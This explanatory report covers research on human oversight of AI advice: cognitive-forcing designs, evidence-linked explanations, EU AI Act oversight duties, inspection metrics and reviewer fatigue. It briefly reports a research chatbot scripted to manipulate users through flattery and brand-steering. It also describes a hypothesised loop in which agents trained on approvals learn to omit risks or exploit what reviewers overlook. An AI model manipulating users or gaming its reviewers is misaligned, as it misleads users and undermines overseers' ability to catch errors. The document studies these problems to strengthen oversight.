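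Two ordinary designs showed the suggestion at once, with an explanation of how much carbohydrate each swap would save and how similar it would taste. When the AI was unsure, one also showed its confidence. Three forcing designs used the same suggestions and explanations but delayed them. In one, participants saw the advice only if they clicked a button. In another, they made their own decision first and could then revise it, much as the radiologists at Urbanside did. In the last, they waited 30 seconds while a message said the AI was processing the image.

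| | No AI | Ordinary explanations | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the main carbohydrate source, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Chose the best complete swap, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |

Forcing people to think before accepting the AI's advice cut acceptance of the wrong ingredient by 16 percentage points. This recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to wrong advice, but participants who saw wrong advice still did much worse than people who had no AI. For the complete swap, acceptance of wrong advice fell only from 30% to 26%, which could be due to chance.

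Forcing did not improve decisions overall, apparently because it also led people to reject good advice. The table implies that, when the AI was right, participants identified a meal's main carbohydrate source about 72% of the time with ordinary explanations and 67% with forcing. At those rates, forcing raises accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about one time in five. If the AI were wrong 5% of the time, forcing would lower the share of correct answers by nearly four percentage points.

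That threshold is rough, because the five-point loss may be partly chance and people may treat a more accurate tool differently. It also gives every mistake equal weight, though a hospital might accept several rejections of good advice to prevent one dangerous error.

The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment can't show which is best. Some could be much more burdensome than others in practice. A breast specialist with 100 patients a day would spend 50 minutes a day waiting if each patient's result took 30 seconds to appear, whether or not the AI was right.

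### Lower ratings and the liking for effort

Buçinca and colleagues report a trade-off: people gave the worst ratings to the designs that most reduced their acceptance of wrong AI advice. The individual ratings support this only in part. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the ordinary ones (2.95 against 2.64). They also trusted the forcing designs slightly less (3.72 against 3.91) and were slightly less keen to use them often (3.62 against 3.78), but both of these differences could be due to chance.

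The other evidence for the trade-off is a correlation. When the AI was wrong, participants tended to do better with designs that they liked and trusted less. Forcing people to think could produce this pattern, but so could differences between people, since people who distrust an AI will probably reject more of its advice whatever the design.

The researchers also measured need for cognition, a trait that reflects how much someone enjoys effortful thinking, and split participants into two halves by score. In the higher-scoring half, forcing cut acceptance of the wrong ingredient from 77% to 57%. In the lower-scoring half, acceptance fell from 50% to 37%, which was not statistically significant. When the AI was wrong, the share who found the best complete swap rose from 2% to 11% in the higher-scoring half and from 3% to 6% in the lower-scoring half, where the change could again be due to chance.

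People who liked mental effort already did better at the task, so Buçinca and colleagues warn that forcing people to think before accepting AI advice could widen the gap. This is plausible, but the evidence is modest. The researchers split participants into halves by how much they liked mental effort, and both halves got much better at finding the main carbohydrate source when the AI was wrong, from 8% to 29% in one half and from 9% to 26% in the other. They also analysed each half separately, and a significant result in only one half is weak evidence that the halves differ.

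Later work sometimes misreports this finding. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) cites the experiment for the claim that people with a low need for cognition accept more wrong advice. In the experiment, when given ordinary explanations, they accepted less of it than people with a high need for cognition (50% compared with 77%), partly because they more often chose some other wrong ingredient.

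The people who gained most from the forcing steps also disliked them. In the half of participants who liked effortful thinking more, trust fell significantly, from 3.89 to 3.56, as did willingness to make frequent use of the design, from 3.75 to 3.44. Ratings in the other half did not change significantly. Buçinca and colleagues suggest stricter steps for people who are less inclined to think hard. They would also save the most effective steps for the few cases where those steps are likely to change the decision, so the software would have to predict which cases those are.

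### Plans, warnings and violence risk

Newer AI tools often produce a plan and a long draft, rather than advice on a single choice such as a meal. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested ways to make people think before accepting this kind of output. Their 214 participants reviewed AI-written plans for writing tasks and the drafts based on them. In one task, the AI analysed nearly 1,000 words of product reviews. The researchers put an error, such as a missing step, into three of the five plans and carried it over into the draft.

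Participants judged whether the work was ready, went through the forcing step and then judged it again. One group had to pick a step in the plan and say what the AI must have assumed. Another had to name the most critical step and say what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both exercises, and a control group just clicked a button to proceed.

The question about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without adding to participants' mental load. Doing both exercises brought no clear extra benefit and may have been worse than doing one. Participants considered the what-if question more helpful, so their opinions were a poor guide to what worked, as with the SLOW checklist. The success of the assumptions question fits the earlier evidence from Claude Code that people engage more with plans than with single commands. But participants had to use the AI and could earn a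 bonus for good feedback, so they had more reason to look for faults than someone rushing to finish a report.

A timely warning may work without forcing people to think. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026), 150 people planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that the researchers had scripted to steer them, for instance by flattering them or favouring a brand. Separate software monitored the conversation. Participants followed 71.7% of the steered recommendations without its help, and 53.7% when it warned them at the moment of manipulation.

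When the warning also required a written response, participants followed 63.0% of the advice, which was not reliably different from the rate with no warning or with a simple one. The five groups averaged only 30 people each, so the experiment can't show that writing made the warning less effective, but it does show that requiring extra effort doesn't automatically protect people more. Briefing people about manipulation beforehand did not significantly reduce compliance either, with or without a forcing step.

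Vejandla and colleagues (2026) tested three forcing designs in an experiment on psychiatric violence risk, in which 373 participants received biased AI recommendations. According to Poonsiriwong and colleagues, none of the designs reduced the bias in people's decisions, and the failure was most marked among participants with a low need for cognition. The task may partly explain why the result differed from that of the meal experiment. Someone who looks again at a photograph may spot the rice that the AI missed, but thinking longer about whether a patient will become violent may not reveal any new information. The bone-age radiologists at Urbanside had the same problem when they re-examined a flat X-ray.

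Changing the form of the advice has worked better in a similar setting. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022) describes a web experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts chose between medical and police help for people in a mental health crisis. Without AI advice, their decisions were unbiased. When a biased AI told them what to do, both groups chose police help more often for African-American or Muslim men. When the AI gave a descriptive flag instead of a recommendation, their decisions stayed unbiased. Participants who saw the flag had to decide for themselves what to do, but they faced no added wait or question.

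That experiment used clinicians, but they were answering questions online. Most research on this subject uses people with no relevant expertise. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people accept good AI advice and reject bad advice. Novices took part in 20 of them. The experiments tested many remedies besides forcing. Seven found that the remedy helped, five that it did harm, and six found no clear effect. Professionals may notice more errors than novices, but they also have patients or clients waiting, and tests on paid novices don't capture either difference.

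### Making the check cheaper

A rival approach to forcing, which slows down careless acceptance, is to make AI advice quicker to check so that more people will find checking worthwhile. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, though not always consciously, when they choose between doing the task alone, verifying the AI's answer and simply accepting it. If an explanation takes as much effort to check as the task takes to do, people have little reason to verify the answer.

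Ordinary explanations often fail, possibly because they save people little effort. In the meal experiment, working through the AI's figures took roughly as much effort as judging the meal unaided, so participants had little to gain from reading them.

Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five studies with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its proposed path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced the path could see the mistake.

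In the first study, which had 340 participants, people who saw only the AI's suggested exit accepted more wrong answers as the mazes got harder. Adding a highlighted path as an explanation made no difference in small and medium mazes. In the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares, it reduced acceptance of wrong exits and increased the share of correct answers. Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected it to help in medium mazes too, so the theory predicted the direction of the effect better than the difficulty at which explanations start to help.

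The other studies varied how much effort it took to check the AI's advice and how much people were paid for correct answers. Explanations that were easier to follow did more to reduce how often people accepted wrong advice. A path highlighted on the maze, for example, takes less effort to check than written directions such as "left, up, right, up", which the reader has to trace. People also accepted wrong advice less often when the pay for correct answers was higher. This supports the idea that people accept wrong advice partly by choice.

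Partial explanations combine explanation with forced effort by leaving people to work out the rest of the explanation themselves. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025) gave people an AI solution with a partial explanation, a full one or none. In one study, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in another, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong suggestions. But Poonsiriwong and colleagues, who summarise the work, say that showing the complete solution was more effective still, which favours making advice easy to check over forcing people to put in effort.

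Maze solutions are unusually easy to check, because a person can quickly trace the line and see whether it crosses a wall. For an AI-written case note, the nearest equivalent would be a link from each sentence to the matching moment in the recording. A social worker could then check an alarming statement in seconds. To find anything the draft had left out, someone would still have to remember the meeting or listen to more of the recording.

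*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested quick access to evidence with 208 online workers. Each worker looked at eight factual claims. Each claim came with an AI verdict and two source documents that opened with a click in the same window. Workers had up to five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the verdict or call for more research. They overwhelmingly named the documents as the most useful information, whether or not the AI was right. When they also had a written explanation, they consulted the documents less, but they went back to them if the explanation seemed weak.

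In earlier research that Warren and colleagues cite, people opened linked sources on other websites only 22% to 28% of the time. Putting the evidence beside the answer may therefore encourage checking, although the tasks differed too much for a direct comparison. People may also call a document useful without reaching a better decision with it.

Easy access to evidence can even lead people to ignore the AI. In early trial sessions, Warren and colleagues asked participants whether each claim was true, and people often got absorbed in the documents and paid little attention to the AI. The researchers then changed the question to whether participants would use the AI's verdict. A fact-checker with plenty of time may be right to read the documents and ignore the verdict, but doing so saves no time, and organisations usually buy the tool to save time.

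### Wrong acceptances, final decisions and continued use

A safeguard can reduce how often people accept wrong advice without improving their decisions overall, as the forcing designs in the meal experiment did. In the hardest mazes, easy explanations both reduced wrong acceptances and improved decisions overall. If only wrong acceptances are measured, a design could score extremely well by persuading people to reject all of the AI's advice.

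Short experiments with paid participants seldom measure a separate outcome, whether people keep using the tool. Participants in the meal experiment earned $2.50 for about 15 minutes. They could say they disliked a design, but they could not switch to another tool and still do the paid task. Doctors and programmers can often switch and keep working, as the security researchers who moved to other models did.

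Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that people may resist systems with forcing steps. Losing even a few users could cancel the benefit. In their study, people found the main carbohydrate source 57% of the time with forcing steps, 56% with ordinary explanations and 42% without AI. The one-point advantage over ordinary explanations may be due to chance. It would also disappear if one user in fifteen gave up the tool because of the forcing step and went back to working alone, since the average would fall to 56%.

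The psychologist Giuseppe Riva expects people to abandon demanding tools in routine work but thinks professionals in medicine or law may accept more effort, according to Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*. The article adds that such fields may attract people who like to reason. That may help less than the article suggests, because when Buçinca and colleagues added steps that forced people to think, it was the participants who enjoyed effort whose ratings fell.

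The SLOW trial recruited volunteers who could leave at any time, and about three-quarters left early or gave unusable answers. The remaining groups were about equal in size, so the checklist probably didn't drive away many more people than the cases themselves did. But the trial was a single online session, so it can't show what happens when the same questions appear twenty times a day. People may learn to type the same few words into every box, much as doctors learn to recognise an alert by its shape and dismiss it.

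To measure continued use, an employer could randomly assign teams to use a tool in its ordinary form, with a forcing step, or with evidence beside each answer, and let staff stop using it. After several months, the employer would compare how many people still used each version, how long each case took and how many errors remained in a sample of finished work. The sample should include cases from staff who had stopped using the tool, because otherwise a version that only the most careful staff kept using would look the safest.

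## The human oversight duty in the EU AI Act

Employers or developers chose most of the checks in the earlier cases. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, will make human oversight a legal duty for high-risk AI systems. The National Law Review lists AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among these systems. AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, can also be high-risk. The duty could therefore cover software that scores mammograms, as in the MASAI trial, but would not normally cover a coding agent that writes ordinary business software.

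### Duties of developers and employers

Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under the amended text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to understand the system well enough to monitor it, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse that output in any particular situation, and stop the system safely. Developers can build the necessary safeguards into the system or tell the deployer, the organisation that uses it, what to put in place.

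The duty concerning automation bias is weaker than it may sound. Reading a warning makes an overseer aware of the bias, but they may still defer to the machine, like the people Poonsiriwong and colleagues briefed about manipulative chatbots.

A stricter rule covers remote biometric identification, such as using face recognition to identify people in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. Separate checks catch more mistakes. Suppose each person wrongly confirms one false match in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will confirm only one in a hundred. If the second person sees the first one's answer and defers to it, the rate stays close to one in ten. But police, migration, border and asylum authorities, which make some of the identifications with the gravest consequences, don't need the second person where the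 requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law.

Employers and other deployers have their own duties, set out in the European Commission's text of *Article 26*. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months.

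Neither article mentions time or workload. A regulator might interpret "support" to include enough time to read each case. But Article 26 also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. An employer could appoint a trained overseer with full authority to reject the AI's output, give that person 300 cases a day and argue that it had complied.

### Later dates and missing standards

These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for standalone systems, such as those used in recruitment and lending. For AI in regulated products, it postponed them from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 (Future of Privacy Forum, *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline*, 2026).

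The law firm CMS attributes the delay to late standards and guidance, and to the slow creation of national authorities. The European Commission also cited the lack of harmonised standards when it proposed the amendment. These standards set out the technical detail of a broad legal duty, and developers who follow one can generally presume that they comply with the matching part of the law. Without them, each developer has to decide what "effectively" means in Article 14.

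Official guidance has so far concentrated on which systems the rules cover. In May 2026, the Commission published draft guidelines on classifying systems as high-risk, according to Mayer Brown (2026). The guidelines help a bank find out whether it has an oversight duty, but it also needs to know how many loan applications one person can properly oversee in a day.

### Ben Green's case against relying on overseers

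Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, questioned this type of rule before the EU adopted the Act. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green surveyed 41 policies and argued that the evidence suggests people cannot do the oversight these policies require. People struggle to tell an algorithm's good advice from bad, so they accept errors and override correct results.

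Green's second objection follows from this. When people wrongly assume that oversight works, a flawed algorithm looks acceptable. The agency can adopt the tool because a person has the final say, and when something goes wrong, both the agency and the company that sold it can blame that person. Ineffective oversight may therefore be worse than none, because without it the agency might have rejected the tool.

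Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all and show empirical evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review this justification through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only with approval.

An agency could gather some of this evidence with old cases whose correct outcome is known. It would have some staff decide the cases alone, other staff decide them with the AI's advice, and the AI decide them alone. Suppose that in 1,000 cases the staff make 120 errors, the AI makes 80, and the AI with an overseer makes 78. If each review takes five minutes, the overseers spend about 83 hours to prevent two errors. The agency would have good reason to use the AI, but it could hardly count the overseer as a safeguard.

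One of the three departments at Urbanside did engage with its tool, which counts against any general claim that people cannot oversee AI but supports Green's demand for evidence about each use. A more serious objection is delay. While an agency waits for proof and public approval, overworked staff continue to decide alone, and in the example they make more errors than the AI.

The Act does not go as far as Green's proposal. The five abilities in Article 14 describe what overseers are equipped to do, not how many errors they catch, although a strict regulator could argue that nobody can call oversight effective without testing it. Mitchell and colleagues, who cite Green, similarly criticise governance frameworks in general because they list what overseers should be able to do but include little on whether a person can realistically do it at each decision.

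### Recruiters and bankers in Italy and Germany

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre on whether human overseers prevent discrimination.

The researchers recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany as "applicants". To imitate work, the applicants added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. To imitate borrowing, they received a loan, which tripled in value, and chose how much to pay back. The researchers then trained AI models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality as well as age, education, income and an interview score. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality.

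Next, 1,411 recruitment and banking professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. About a third had no AI, a third had advice from a fair model and a third from a generic one. The researchers told the last group that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

They followed the two kinds of AI about equally, but not very closely. Even when the AI clearly graded one applicant higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely more often than by chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice.

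The generic AI still changed who was successful. Without AI, the professionals favoured women over men and Germans over Italians. With the generic AI, which was strongly biased towards men, they favoured men and Germans. The fair AI removed the gender gap but did not reduce the nationality bias.

An AI can cause discrimination even if it influences an overseer's choices only slightly. If an overseer chooses between a man and an equally qualified woman 1,000 times, and the AI raises the man's chance of being chosen from 50% to 55%, men will get about 550 of the jobs and women about 450. The overseer has ignored the AI most of the time, and no single choice looks suspicious.

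Gaudeul and colleagues describe the professionals' behaviour as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. People's own preferences had about the same effect on their choices with a fair AI, a generic AI or no AI, so the advice neither strengthened nor restrained their biases. The researchers also conclude that people overrode the fair AI partly to suit their own preferences, which is true in the sense that preferences continued to affect choices.

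The experiment is good evidence that having a person make the final choice doesn't by itself remove an AI's bias. It is weaker evidence about overseers whose job is to look for discrimination, because the professionals in the experiment earned money by picking strong performers. The generic models were also more accurate than the fair ones in the researchers' tests, at about 91% to 92% compared with 85%, so a participant who cared only about pay had a reason to follow the generic models.

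Real employers may create the same conflict. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 of the professionals, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. The Commission's EU Policy Lab recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases (*Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination*, 2025). Article 26 requires training but doesn't mention such feedback.

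### Unequal effort in a Home Office tool

An overseer's choice can also depend on how much work each option involves. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend what immigration officials should consider doing next. An official accepts or rejects each recommendation. The Act does not bind the Home Office, and IPIC may not count as AI, since the ministry describes it as a set of rules not trained on data. But any AI tool could give its overseer the same choice between accepting and rejecting.

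The campaign group Privacy International obtained training materials for IPIC after a year of freedom of information requests. In *Automating the hostile environment*, the group reports that officials have to give an explanation when they reject a recommendation but not when they accept one. They also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. The group fears that officials with large backlogs will approve recommendations without examining them.

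The government's reply appears in *Decision notice* (2024), from the Information Commissioner's Office, which handles disputes over official information. The Home Office says there are no targets for how many recommendations officials accept or reject, and that staff are encouraged to reject any that are inappropriate. Once a recommendation is accepted, an official still has to enter the action in the main casework system to carry it out. The Home Office also checks a random sample from its data and rules every year.

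The ICO accepted this account while deciding whether the Home Office could keep parts of the documents secret, but it did not test how carefully officials review recommendations. The account also does not contradict the report about explanations, which is based on Privacy International's reading of the training materials.

The two sides also disagree about what the tool covers. Privacy International found references to bail conditions and deportations in the training materials. The Home Office replied that IPIC only helps decide which case an official should work on next, and does not recommend whether to grant bail or refuse an application.

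Suppose an official receives 100 recommendations, ten of them wrong. Reading each file takes four minutes, and explaining a rejection takes three. Doing everything properly takes 400 minutes of reading and 30 of explanation. Accepting everything unread therefore saves mostly reading time, and avoiding explanations is the smaller temptation. But explanations add work only when the official rejects a recommendation, so someone who has read the file and is unsure can finish at once by agreeing or spend three more minutes objecting.

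The later step in the casework system could cancel this advantage. If entering an accepted action takes five minutes, rejecting is quicker overall, even with the explanation. But officials may see the entry as progress on the case and the explanation as extra paperwork. Privacy International gives no timings or acceptance rate, so its findings show that rejecting takes more paperwork inside the tool, but not how often this changed a decision. Computer Weekly reports that the group later filed a legal complaint claiming that such "design nudges" encourage officials to accept recommendations with little scrutiny.

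Asking officials why they rejected a recommendation can show designers which rules are faulty, and may discourage officials from acting on prejudice. A fairer arrangement would select one in ten of all decisions at random, after they are made, and ask officials to explain them. In the example, officials would give ten explanations, which would still take 30 minutes, but agreeing would no longer be easier than rejecting. Designers would get fewer explanations of rejections, so the Home Office could let officials pick a reason for the other rejections from a short list.

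### What an inspector could measure

Many organisations have little evidence of human oversight to show an inspector. Teams point to an organisational chart and assume that it proves oversight, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The chart names the overseer, but an inspector also has to find out what that person does with the AI's output. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that traditional compliance tests cannot easily deal with a requirement for effective oversight.

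The share of recommendations that overseers reject can be misleading, as override rates for hospital alerts are. In each of the hypothetical offices below, staff review 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and reject 50.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 45 | 5 |
| Correct recommendations rejected | 5 | 45 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 55 | 95 |
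| Correct recommendations accepted | 895 | 855 |

Both offices reject 5% of the AI's recommendations, but staff in Office A catch 45 of the 100 errors, while those in Office B do no better than chance. An inspector could tell the offices apart by having independent experts decide the same cases without seeing the AI's recommendation or the official's answer. Reviewing all 50 of Office B's rejections this way would quickly show that its staff aren't picking out the errors.

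The experts would also need to review accepted cases, because an office that rejects only the most obvious errors can be right about every rejection and still miss almost all the errors. This takes a larger sample, since among 200 accepted cases the experts would expect to find about 12 errors from Office A and 20 from Office B, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Employers could also plant known errors. Even experts will disagree about some decisions, such as whom to hire, so the inspector should have two of them judge each case and check how often they agree.

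Timing is easier to check. If a file takes four minutes to read and officials typically approve it in 15 seconds, they are probably not reading it. But an experienced person can settle easy cases quickly, so comparing easy cases with difficult ones is more revealing. Someone who is paying attention will usually spend longer on the difficult ones. Article 26 gives inspectors at least six months of logs, but these may record only what the system did. Measuring the overseer's time may require further records, and staff will reasonably want to know whether their managers can also use those records.

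An inspector can check the workload before examining individual decisions. An official with 200 files a day would need more than 13 hours to read them at four minutes each, so an employer who sets that workload cannot expect every file to be read properly. The inspector could then time every step of accepting one recommendation and rejecting another, including any later paperwork.

To detect the kind of bias the Joint Research Centre found, the inspector would have to compare outcomes for men and women, or for different nationalities, over hundreds of decisions. The comparison should include decisions made without the AI, because the professionals in that experiment were biased before they had any advice.

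Authority is harder to measure, but the inspector could pick 20 recent rejections and find out how many a manager reversed and whether anyone criticised the official for the delay. If nobody has ever stopped the system, the inspector could ask the person on duty to stop it during a planned test and see whether they know how and whether they phone a manager for permission first.

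## How employers can keep reviewers attentive

Inspectors are only there occasionally, so employers have to keep reviewers attentive from day to day. In August 2026, Mitchell and colleagues proposed six groups of measures for doing this, but they haven't tested them. They were writing about AI agents, though most of the measures would suit anyone who reviews an AI's work. Some of the best evidence comes from airport security, where people spend their working days looking for dangers that rarely appear.

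### How supervising AI wears people down

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Skill fades without practice, as Bainbridge warned in 1983, and people who learn a job with AI may never acquire it. Reviewers also tire of repeated approvals and start to rely on quick signs of quality, such as a fluent explanation or code that passes its tests. Mitchell and colleagues add that careless review could make the AI worse.

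Developers often train AI models on people's ratings, and judge agents partly by how often users reject their work. Suppose tired reviewers approve an agent's plan 80% of the time when it lists three risks, and 95% of the time when the same plan leaves them out. A developer who counts approvals as successes will train the agent towards leaving out risks, which makes the next review harder to do well. Mitchell and colleagues also fear that an agent could learn which failures reviewers tend to overlook.

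They present this feedback loop as a possibility. They cite research in which people preferred and trusted models that flattered them, so ratings can reward the wrong behaviour, but they give no example of careless approvals changing an agent. They also note that developers increasingly replace human ratings with feedback from AI, which they think makes human feedback less likely to correct the problem. But this would also weaken the loop, because tired reviewers would supply less of the training data. Either way, they sensibly recommend that developers compare approvals with an independent measure of review quality before training on them.

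### Six groups of measures

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Deliberate friction | Reviewers record their own view before they see the AI's, or say what assumption an approval rests on |
| Choosing which decisions need a person | The agent acts alone within set limits, software checks routine points, and people review related changes together |
| Monitoring the quality of review | Managers track review times, approval rates and requests for more evidence, plant known errors and audit old decisions |
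| Training | Staff regularly work without AI, learn which errors to expect and learn to notice when their attention slips |
| Workload and scheduling | Staff take compulsory breaks, rotate between tasks and share long jobs in shifts |
| Design of the reviewer's job | Reviewers know the subject, gain nothing from an approval and earn rewards for careful work instead of volume |

Developers control most of the first two groups of measures because they build the interface, while employers control the last three. Mitchell and colleagues want organisations to combine several measures. They point out that breaks, rotation, planted errors and audits don't depend on the reviewer's judgement at that moment, so they still work when that judgement has worsened. Friction does depend on the reviewer's judgement, which may be one reason experiments with cognitive forcing gave mixed results.

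### False weapons in real luggage

Airports have planted errors for many years. Their software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag, typically in 1% to 4% of bags. When a security officer reports a threat, the system immediately shows whether it was planted. If it was, the officer examines the bag again without it. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, explain that airports use the system to measure officers' performance and to make up for how rarely real weapons appear.

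People searching images miss more targets when targets are rare. In an experiment cited in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much readier to answer that nothing was there, but their ability to tell targets from other objects showed no consistent change. If reviewing AI drafts works the same way, a doctor who has approved 500 good letters can still recognise a wrong dose but no longer expects to see one.

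Planting extra targets can partly reverse this. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to find a rare letter T or O among similar shapes. In one experiment, 81 students did the task with and without planted targets, most of which were the same letter. Planting raised the share of real targets they found from 70.5% to 78.9% for the letter planted most often. For the other letter, the rise from 66.9% to 69.9% could be due to chance. In another experiment, students got no better at finding a letter that the researchers never planted. Eye tracking showed that people looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen most often, which may explain these results.

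If an employer plants only misspelt names in AI case notes, social workers may learn to find those but still miss an invented statement about suicidal thoughts. Planted errors should come from a varied and growing collection of real mistakes, though this can't include kinds of error that nobody has noticed yet. The software must also remove every planted error before the work goes out, because a false dose that the doctor misses could reach a patient.

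The effect of planted targets on attention may also be smaller at work than in the laboratory. Becker and colleagues added 50 planted targets to 150 real trials, so they made up a quarter of what the students saw, compared with a few per cent at an airport. Becker and colleagues cite a study in which airports that adopted planted images detected more threats than airports that had not, but much of the performance data is secret, so the size of the benefit is hard to judge. A second reader may work just as well, since inserted test cases did not improve detection over double screening, according to the full title of *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

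Becker and colleagues recommend telling people at once when they miss a planted target. But Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every item made people even more inclined to report nothing, probably because it mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. Employers should therefore reveal each planted error to the reviewer, but not confirm every time that a draft had no errors.

### How many days a fair score takes

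Suppose an employer plants an error in 1% of items and a reviewer handles 200 items a day, which makes two planted errors a day. Let n be the number of planted errors so far and p the reviewer's true catch rate. In about 95 cases out of 100, the measured rate will be within

2 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

of the true one. The table applies this to a reviewer who catches 80% of errors.

| Working days | Planted errors | Margin either side of 80% |
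|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 18 percentage points |
| 50 | 100 | 8 percentage points |
| 107 | 214 | 5 percentage points |
| 241 | 482 | 4 percentage points |

After two weeks, the score is almost useless for judging the reviewer. After ten weeks, or fifty working days, it is a usable first estimate, because the measured rate will probably be between 72% and 88%.

Airport data lead to a similar answer. Buser and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners over four years. They calculated reliability, the share of the differences between people's scores that comes from real differences in performance rather than luck. About 100 images per person gave a reliability of 0.7, as long as screeners were missing more than a tenth of them. A reliability of 0.7 is enough for a first indication or for comparing groups. If a score has consequences for someone, such as compulsory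 retraining, they recommend at least 0.8, which took 214 images on average, or 107 days in the example. Reviewers elsewhere may differ from one another more or less than these screeners did, which would change the number of images needed.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest using missed planted errors to trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. Acting on a single miss would mostly mean responding to chance. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors will miss one of the two planted each day about every two and a half days, however alert they are. Planted errors can measure a whole team's performance much faster. Ten reviewers see 100 of them in five days, so a manager could soon tell whether a new quota or a new version of the AI had lowered the team's catch rate.

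The scores partly reflect real performance. The airport also ran almost 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items in their baggage. Screeners found 79% of these items, and those who did better on planted images also did better on the covert tests. A typical screener had a 79% chance of finding an item, while one whose planted-image score was one standard deviation higher had about an 85% chance. But screeners caught a larger share of the planted images than of the smuggled items, so a reviewer who catches 90% of planted errors may catch a smaller share of real ones.

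Easy or familiar images make the scores less useful. Over the four years, the average score rose, and so did the number of images required for a reliability of 0.7, from 93 to 189. Screeners may have become better at their job or learned to recognise the stored weapons. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 planted images. After correction for how the researchers chose the images, 34% looked unrealistic in some way, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse where no terrorist would hide it. Screeners could raise their scores by looking for signs of fakery instead of weapons. Images of loose items in a tray looked unrealistic far more often (65%) than images of bags (8%), so employers can reduce the problem by choosing carefully where to plant errors.

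### Practice without AI

The best-documented account of fading skill among the sources here would be easy to mistake for a success story.

 

Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026), in *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, studied a North American hospital system for a year after it introduced an AI tool for planning radiation treatment. Their 42 participants were doctors, physicists, treatment planners and administrators. Planning became 15% faster and the plans improved slightly. But one planner, who used to draw up three or four candidate plans by hand, now often stopped after one or two. By the ninth month, at least three planners said they had become slower at working by hand. When the researchers asked a couple of them to make a plan without AI, they took longer than they used to.

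That exercise was informal, and most of the study's evidence is what people said about themselves. Ehsan and colleagues also cite a 2025 colonoscopy study in which doctors who had become used to AI did worse without it. That study measured detection rates, which are firmer evidence than people's sense that their skills have slipped. But it compared doctors' results before and after AI arrived, so it can't rule out the effect of other changes, such as different patients or busier clinics.

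Mitchell and colleagues want staff to do the underlying task regularly without AI. Some of the radiation staff already did this. One person made at least one plan a week by hand. Another ran a weekly contest to predict the AI's plan, and the closest guess won a coffee. The contest takes little time and makes everyone form a view before they see the AI's plan, but it exercises only part of the skill.

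When a participant argued for protected practice time, an administrator replied, "Good luck selling that when we're 15% faster." If a plan takes four hours by hand and 15% less with AI, someone who makes ten plans a week saves six hours. Making one of the ten by hand for practice would use 36 minutes, a tenth of the time saved. An employer who has already filled the six hours with new patients will find even 36 minutes hard to free up.

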